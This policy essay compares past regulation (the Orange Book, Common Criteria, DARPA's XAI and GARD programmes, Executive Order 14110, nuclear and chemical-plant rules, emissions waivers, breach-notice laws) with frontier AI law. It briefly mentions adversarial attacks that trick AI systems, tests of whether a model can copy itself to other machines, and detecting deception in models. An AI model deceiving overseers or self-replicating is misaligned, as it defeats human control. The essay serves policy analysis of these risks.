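In October 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on protecting classified information in shared computers. Its work eventually led to the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The Department of Defense (1985) wanted the criteria to show manufacturers which protections to build, give its staff a measure of how far to trust a product, and supply requirements for purchasing contracts. Government evaluators graded commercial products from D, for minimal protection, up to A.

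For the lower grades, evaluators relied mostly on testing. For the highest class, A1 or "verified design", the developer also had to analyse the design mathematically:

1. It wrote the security policy as a formal model and proved that the model was consistent and could support the policy. One rule, for example, was that a user with only a "secret" clearance could never read a "top secret" file.
2. It wrote a formal specification of the parts of the system that enforced the policy, and showed that the specification agreed with the model.
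3. It showed, by less formal arguments, that the hardware and software matched the specification.
4. It searched for covert channels, which are ways to leak information through something that nobody designed for communication.

A program with access to secret files could keep a shared disk busy for one second to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0. A program without access could then read the secret by timing its own requests to the disk.

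The formal proofs covered the design, not the finished program. The department hoped to extend them to source code, but described most improvements on A1 as "beyond current technology". Even A1 was too demanding for most of the industry. Honeywell made the first computer to earn the grade, but in 1990 Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled a system designed for A1 after years of work, partly because it expected few customers.

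DARPA's interpretability research has a similar purpose, since testing alone can't show that a system will never do something. But developers could reach A1 only because their engineers had written a design. A frontier model's weights come from training, and nobody writes a specification of how the model reaches its answers, so there is no design to compare the weights with. Formal verification would better suit the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that controls who may copy the weights.

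The Orange Book also separated the evaluation of a product from its approval for use. An army base could not put classified files on a computer just because the computer had a good grade. Someone still had to examine how the base had set it up. Frontier models raise the same problem, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once a customer connects it to laboratory equipment.

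### Civilian standards and the NSA

The Orange Book's evaluators worked at the NSA. In 1984 President Reagan widened the agency's role through a directive called NSDD-145. In a memo quoted in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive, which made its director responsible for the security of all US information systems. Many members of Congress did not want an intelligence agency in charge of civilian computers.

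The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the National Bureau of Standards, renamed NIST later in 1988, responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. Classified and other national security systems stayed outside the bureau's control. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judged them suitable. Federal agencies could adopt stricter standards than the compulsory ones. The act gave no agency any power over privately owned information.

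NIST, a civilian agency, could formally reject the NSA's advice, but the NSA had far more specialists, and NIST relied on them. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included an NSA-promoted method of generating random numbers for encryption. After press reports in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into the method, NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. An outside panel advised NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

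Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director decide which AI models count as covered frontier models, which is closer to Reagan's directive than to the act that followed it. Congress could reassign that decision to CAISI, as it did with computer standards in 1987. But the random number episode suggests that CAISI would also need enough expertise of its own to challenge the NSA. The comparison is limited because the 1987 act dealt with the government's own computers, whereas companies own the frontier models and neither agency has a general power to inspect them.

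### Private laboratories and the Common Criteria

In the late 1990s, the United States and several allies replaced their separate grading systems with the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products. In the US, a manufacturer pays an accredited private laboratory to test its product, and a government office reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. From 2002, federal policy required buyers for national security systems to choose evaluated products, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to pay for testing.

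The laboratory tested a product against a "security target", a document in which the manufacturer stated what the product protected and against whom. A manufacturer could choose an undemanding target. Windows 2000 earned a certificate in 2002 at the fourth of seven assurance levels, against requirements that assumed its users were not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but it was little evidence of how well the software would resist a determined attacker on the internet.

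Larkfield AI, the hypothetical developer, could pass a compliance audit in the same way, because it chooses what its framework covers. Around 2009, the American scheme began to replace manufacturers' choices with government requirements for each type of product, such as firewalls, along with tests that laboratories had to run. The FRONTIER Act would move AI policy in a similar direction by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and licensing IVOs.

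The Common Criteria are also the best precedent for IVOs, because private laboratories have done this work under public supervision for decades. They are weaker evidence that the work makes products safer. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that officials had no good measures of the scheme's effectiveness. Evaluations could also take so long that a manufacturer had a newer version on sale before the evaluated one was certified. Such delays would be a bigger problem for frontier models, which developers might replace within months. Evaluating a general-purpose model is also harder than checking a firewall against a list of what it should block, because nobody can list everything the model might do.

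### What DARPA learned before AI Forge

DARPA had already run a large programme on explaining AI systems from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes its aim as building systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in experiments that tested whether the explanations helped.

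DARPA initially assumed that a more explainable system would be less accurate. The researchers found evidence that training a system to explain itself could sometimes improve its performance, because the explanations gave it extra information to learn from. They also found that different people need different kinds of explanation. For example, a doctor needs to explain a diagnosis differently to a patient, a colleague and a review board. The psychology team did not manage to build a computational model of how people understand explanations and produced a descriptive account instead.

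A state that required developers to "explain" their models would therefore need to specify who the explanations are for. It would also need to check that the explanations were true, because user studies can only show that people found them helpful. The systems in the programme were much narrower than today's frontier models, so its results are weak evidence about whether anyone could explain a frontier model.

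GARD, a DARPA programme on robustness that ended in fiscal 2024, dealt with attacks that deceive AI systems. Matt Turek of DARPA gave the example of a sticker that could make a system mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Budget documents called earlier defences "brittle" because their designers had focused on individual attacks and tested the defences poorly. DARPA's *GARD* sets out a more ambitious aim, to find defences that work against broad categories of attack and to develop a theory of why AI systems are vulnerable.

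The programme produced public tools for testing defences, including a virtual testbed called Armory and a set of images of physical attacks. Researchers can use Armory to try a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). The second test is useful because a defence may work only against the attack its inventors had in mind. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, and Turek called the programme's defences state of the art.

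DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a newer programme, says the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", partly because researchers usually test attacks under controlled conditions. GARD evidently gave the military better ways to test robustness, but not a general solution. State officials have even less reason to assume that a developer's filters will hold just because they passed one round of tests.

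### From a voluntary framework to Executive Order 14110

Congress gave federal AI research a statutory basis in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, according to the U.S. Code. The act coordinates research across agencies and directs NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. The act imposes no safety duties on AI companies, but it gives NIST's general work on AI statutory backing, which CAISI still lacks.

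President Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. It directed more than 50 federal entities to take over 100 actions, according to Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. Most of these were instructions to the government. The main exception was section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very powerful general-purpose models. They had to tell the government about:

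- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of adversarial tests, including whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws or copy itself to other machines.

Until the department set its own conditions, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

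No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, and a common estimate put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. The threshold was meant to be temporary, because the order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. California senator Scott Wiener had meanwhile used the same number in SB 1047. The number later appeared in SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, and it is now the main threshold in American frontier AI law, although Biden's order has been rescinded.

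Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, noted that the order used a "Cold War–era law" to impose testing and reporting requirements on AI. Critics had a reasonable point, since Congress had not written the act to supervise a civilian technology continuously. The government could reply that it was asking for information, not deciding which models companies could release. No court settled the question before the order ended. Wilfully ignoring a request for information under the act carried a modest maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

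President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which ended the compulsory federal reports. Some of the rescinded order's tasks later returned in Executive Order 14409, but the Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift between the two, from making AI systems safe towards protecting them from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

| Part of Executive Order 14110 | Nearest counterpart in early December 2026 |
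|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Same number in the three state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act |
| Lower threshold for biological models | None in the three state laws |
| Reports on large computing clusters | None in the three state laws |
| Compulsory reports of test results to the federal government | Public summaries under state law; voluntary testing by CAISI |
| Reports on the protection of weights | A description in the developer's published framework |
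| NIST guide to the risks of generative AI | Still in use, and Texas refers to it in a legal defence |
| Energy Department testing tools and testbeds | Goal in the AI Action Plan; a programme in the Great American AI Act draft |

The states have kept the reporting duty but changed who receives the reports. Biden's order would have given federal experts a developer's test results, though the public might have seen nothing. SB 53 lets anyone read the summaries, but state officials cannot check them against classified information.

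Losing the biological threshold could matter more than losing the reports on clusters. A company might train a model on the DNA of thousands of viruses with 5 × 10^23 operations. Biden's order would have required a report, because that is five times its biological threshold. The three state laws would not cover the model, because it used 1/200 of the computation in their threshold and may not be general-purpose. A state legislature could restore the lower threshold without waiting for Congress.

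CAISI survived the revocation of Biden's order because it did not depend on it. The NIST guide that companies can follow to qualify for the Texas defence did begin as an instruction in that order, so a Republican state now relies on a document that a Democratic president commissioned through an order his Republican successor revoked.

### Nuclear plants

The federal government developed nuclear technology in secret and kept a monopoly on it until Congress let private companies build reactors in 1954. Federal experts held most of the relevant knowledge, so Congress left radiation safety to a federal agency, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A 1959 amendment let states take over regulation of some radioactive materials, but not of reactors. It also preserved their power to regulate for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards".

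Minnesota soon exceeded that power by setting stricter limits on radioactive releases from a power plant than the federal ones. A federal appeals court struck down the state's limits in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year. In 1976, California halted new nuclear plants until federal officials had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Two electricity companies challenged the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983).

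The Supreme Court agreed with the companies that the federal government controlled all of nuclear safety. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and whether it would be reliable and affordable. California argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down when its storage filled up, which would be expensive for customers. The Court accepted this economic purpose and declined to look for legislators' private motives. States could therefore refuse a nuclear plant on economic grounds, even though they could not impose safety requirements such as a thicker concrete wall.

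The next year, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court decided by five votes to four that federal control of safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, had become contaminated, and after her death in a car crash her father sued the plant's owner. The jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. The justices recognised that a large award for unsafe conduct puts pressure on a company much as a safety rule does, but they concluded that Congress had been willing to tolerate that tension.

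The two cases suggest that states would keep some powers if Congress took over the regulation of catastrophic AI risk. SB 53 would probably be preempted because its stated purpose is public safety. California could still refuse to permit a data centre that would overload its electricity grid, and people injured by a model could still sue unless Congress took that right away.

The comparison with nuclear power fails because AI has no comparable federal regulator. States lost control of reactor safety, but in return they got a federal agency that licenses each reactor and stations inspectors at operating plants. No federal official has to approve a frontier model, and CAISI is a small office with no power to compel developers. Leaving AI safety to federal officials would therefore remove state oversight and put little in its place, unless Congress also created a regulator. Another difference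 is that a state can avoid most of a reactor's risks by refusing to host it, whereas a model trained in Texas is just as dangerous to people in California.

### Chemical plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials feared that terrorists might release toxic gas from a chemical plant or steal ingredients for a bomb. In October 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at high-risk plants, but the act left unclear whether federal law would override state rules. New Jersey already had its own rules, and the department's draft regulations suggested that federal law could displace them. In December 2007 Congress amended the act to let states adopt and enforce "more stringent" security rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal law.

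The federal programme resembled a frontier law with an official reviewer. A plant that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to notify the department, which then assessed the plant's risk. A high-risk plant wrote its own security plan. The department could not reject the plan merely because it lacked a particular measure, so one plant might choose guards and another fences and cameras. But it could reject a plan that did not meet its performance standards, and it sent inspectors to check. Larkfield also writes its own plan under SB 53, but no official can reject it.

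Congress let the department's authority expire in July 2023, and more than 3,000 plants no longer had federal duties under the programme. New Jersey's rules did not depend on that authority. If Congress had displaced those stricter rules, the state could have passed new ones after the lapse, but that would have taken time. This is a good argument for a federal floor on AI safety, because state laws would still provide protection if Congress or a federal agency stopped acting.

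A stricter chemical rule mainly affects plants in the state that adopts it, while a stricter frontier AI rule is more likely to change a product used across the country, so the objection about one state governing another is stronger for AI. Stringency is also easier to compare for physical security than for AI. An expert can say whether a second fence and an extra guard improve a plant's protection, but may not be able to say which of two methods is better at detecting deception in a model.

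### Vehicle emissions

California began to control car exhaust before the federal government did, because traffic and geography gave Los Angeles exceptionally bad smog. Car manufacturers did not want to build different vehicles for 50 states. In 1967 Congress largely agreed and barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but it let California apply for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so manufacturers face at most two sets of standards.

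California's standards must be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", so the state can allow slightly more of one pollutant in return for much less of another. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant a waiver unless it finds that California's judgment that its standards are protective enough is arbitrary, that the state has no "compelling and extraordinary conditions" to justify them, or that they are inconsistent with certain federal requirements. Congress could use the "in the aggregate" wording to settle how courts should compare AI laws under Rep. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act.

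The arrangement has let one state try stricter rules before others adopt them, and the EPA has granted California more than a hundred waivers. It has also made California's rules depend on who is President. The EPA refused a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. It withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed congressional resolutions disapproving three more waivers, and California sued.

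Congress could adapt the waiver to frontier AI by setting a national standard and letting California keep a stricter one that other states could copy. Developers would then face at most two sets of rules. But New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53 while changing the parts they thought too weak. Requiring them to copy it exactly would have prevented New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and Illinois's audits, and left other states with only California's experiments to learn from.

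The reason for choosing California is also weaker for AI. California had worse smog than most states, but its residents are not obviously in more danger from a rogue model than people in other states. It does have many of the developers, which may give it better access to expertise. Regulators can measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile on a standard test, but they have no comparable unit for catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to refuse a waiver for political reasons would therefore find it easier to invent a technical reason.

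### Data-breach notices

California also passed the first general state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. It took effect in July 2003. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals had obtained the records of well over 100,000 people, and at first it notified only those in California. After officials in other states protested, it notified the rest. Many states then passed similar laws, and by 2018 all 50 had one.

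This division of power arose without a plan. Congress passed data breach rules for particular sectors, such as health care, but never a general law, partly because its members disagreed about whether a national standard should displace stricter state ones. A company that loses customer data must therefore follow the law of each state where the affected customers live. These laws differ in which data they cover and how soon a company must give notice, so lawyers often prepare a single response that satisfies the strictest applicable rules.

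The laws seem to have done some good. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in a 2011 statistical analysis that they reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average. That effect is modest given how much paperwork the laws require, but the estimate leaves out some benefits, such as companies protecting data more carefully to avoid an embarrassing announcement.

Frontier AI law has begun much as data breach law did, with a California disclosure law, a few states copying it and a stalled debate in Congress. If this continues, developers might eventually face dozens of slightly different laws, but they could still operate. However, the last states acted fifteen years after the first breach law took effect, and AI may change too quickly for that pace.

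The larger difference is that breach notices go to the affected customers, while reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53 go confidentially to a state office. A customer who gets a notice can change her password or freeze her credit, so the notice is useful even if no official reads it. The value of an SB 53 report depends on what the office does with it. Data breaches are also common enough for companies and regulators to learn from hundreds of cases a year. State officials may see only a handful of serious frontier incidents a year, and might have to interpret the law for the first time during an emergency.
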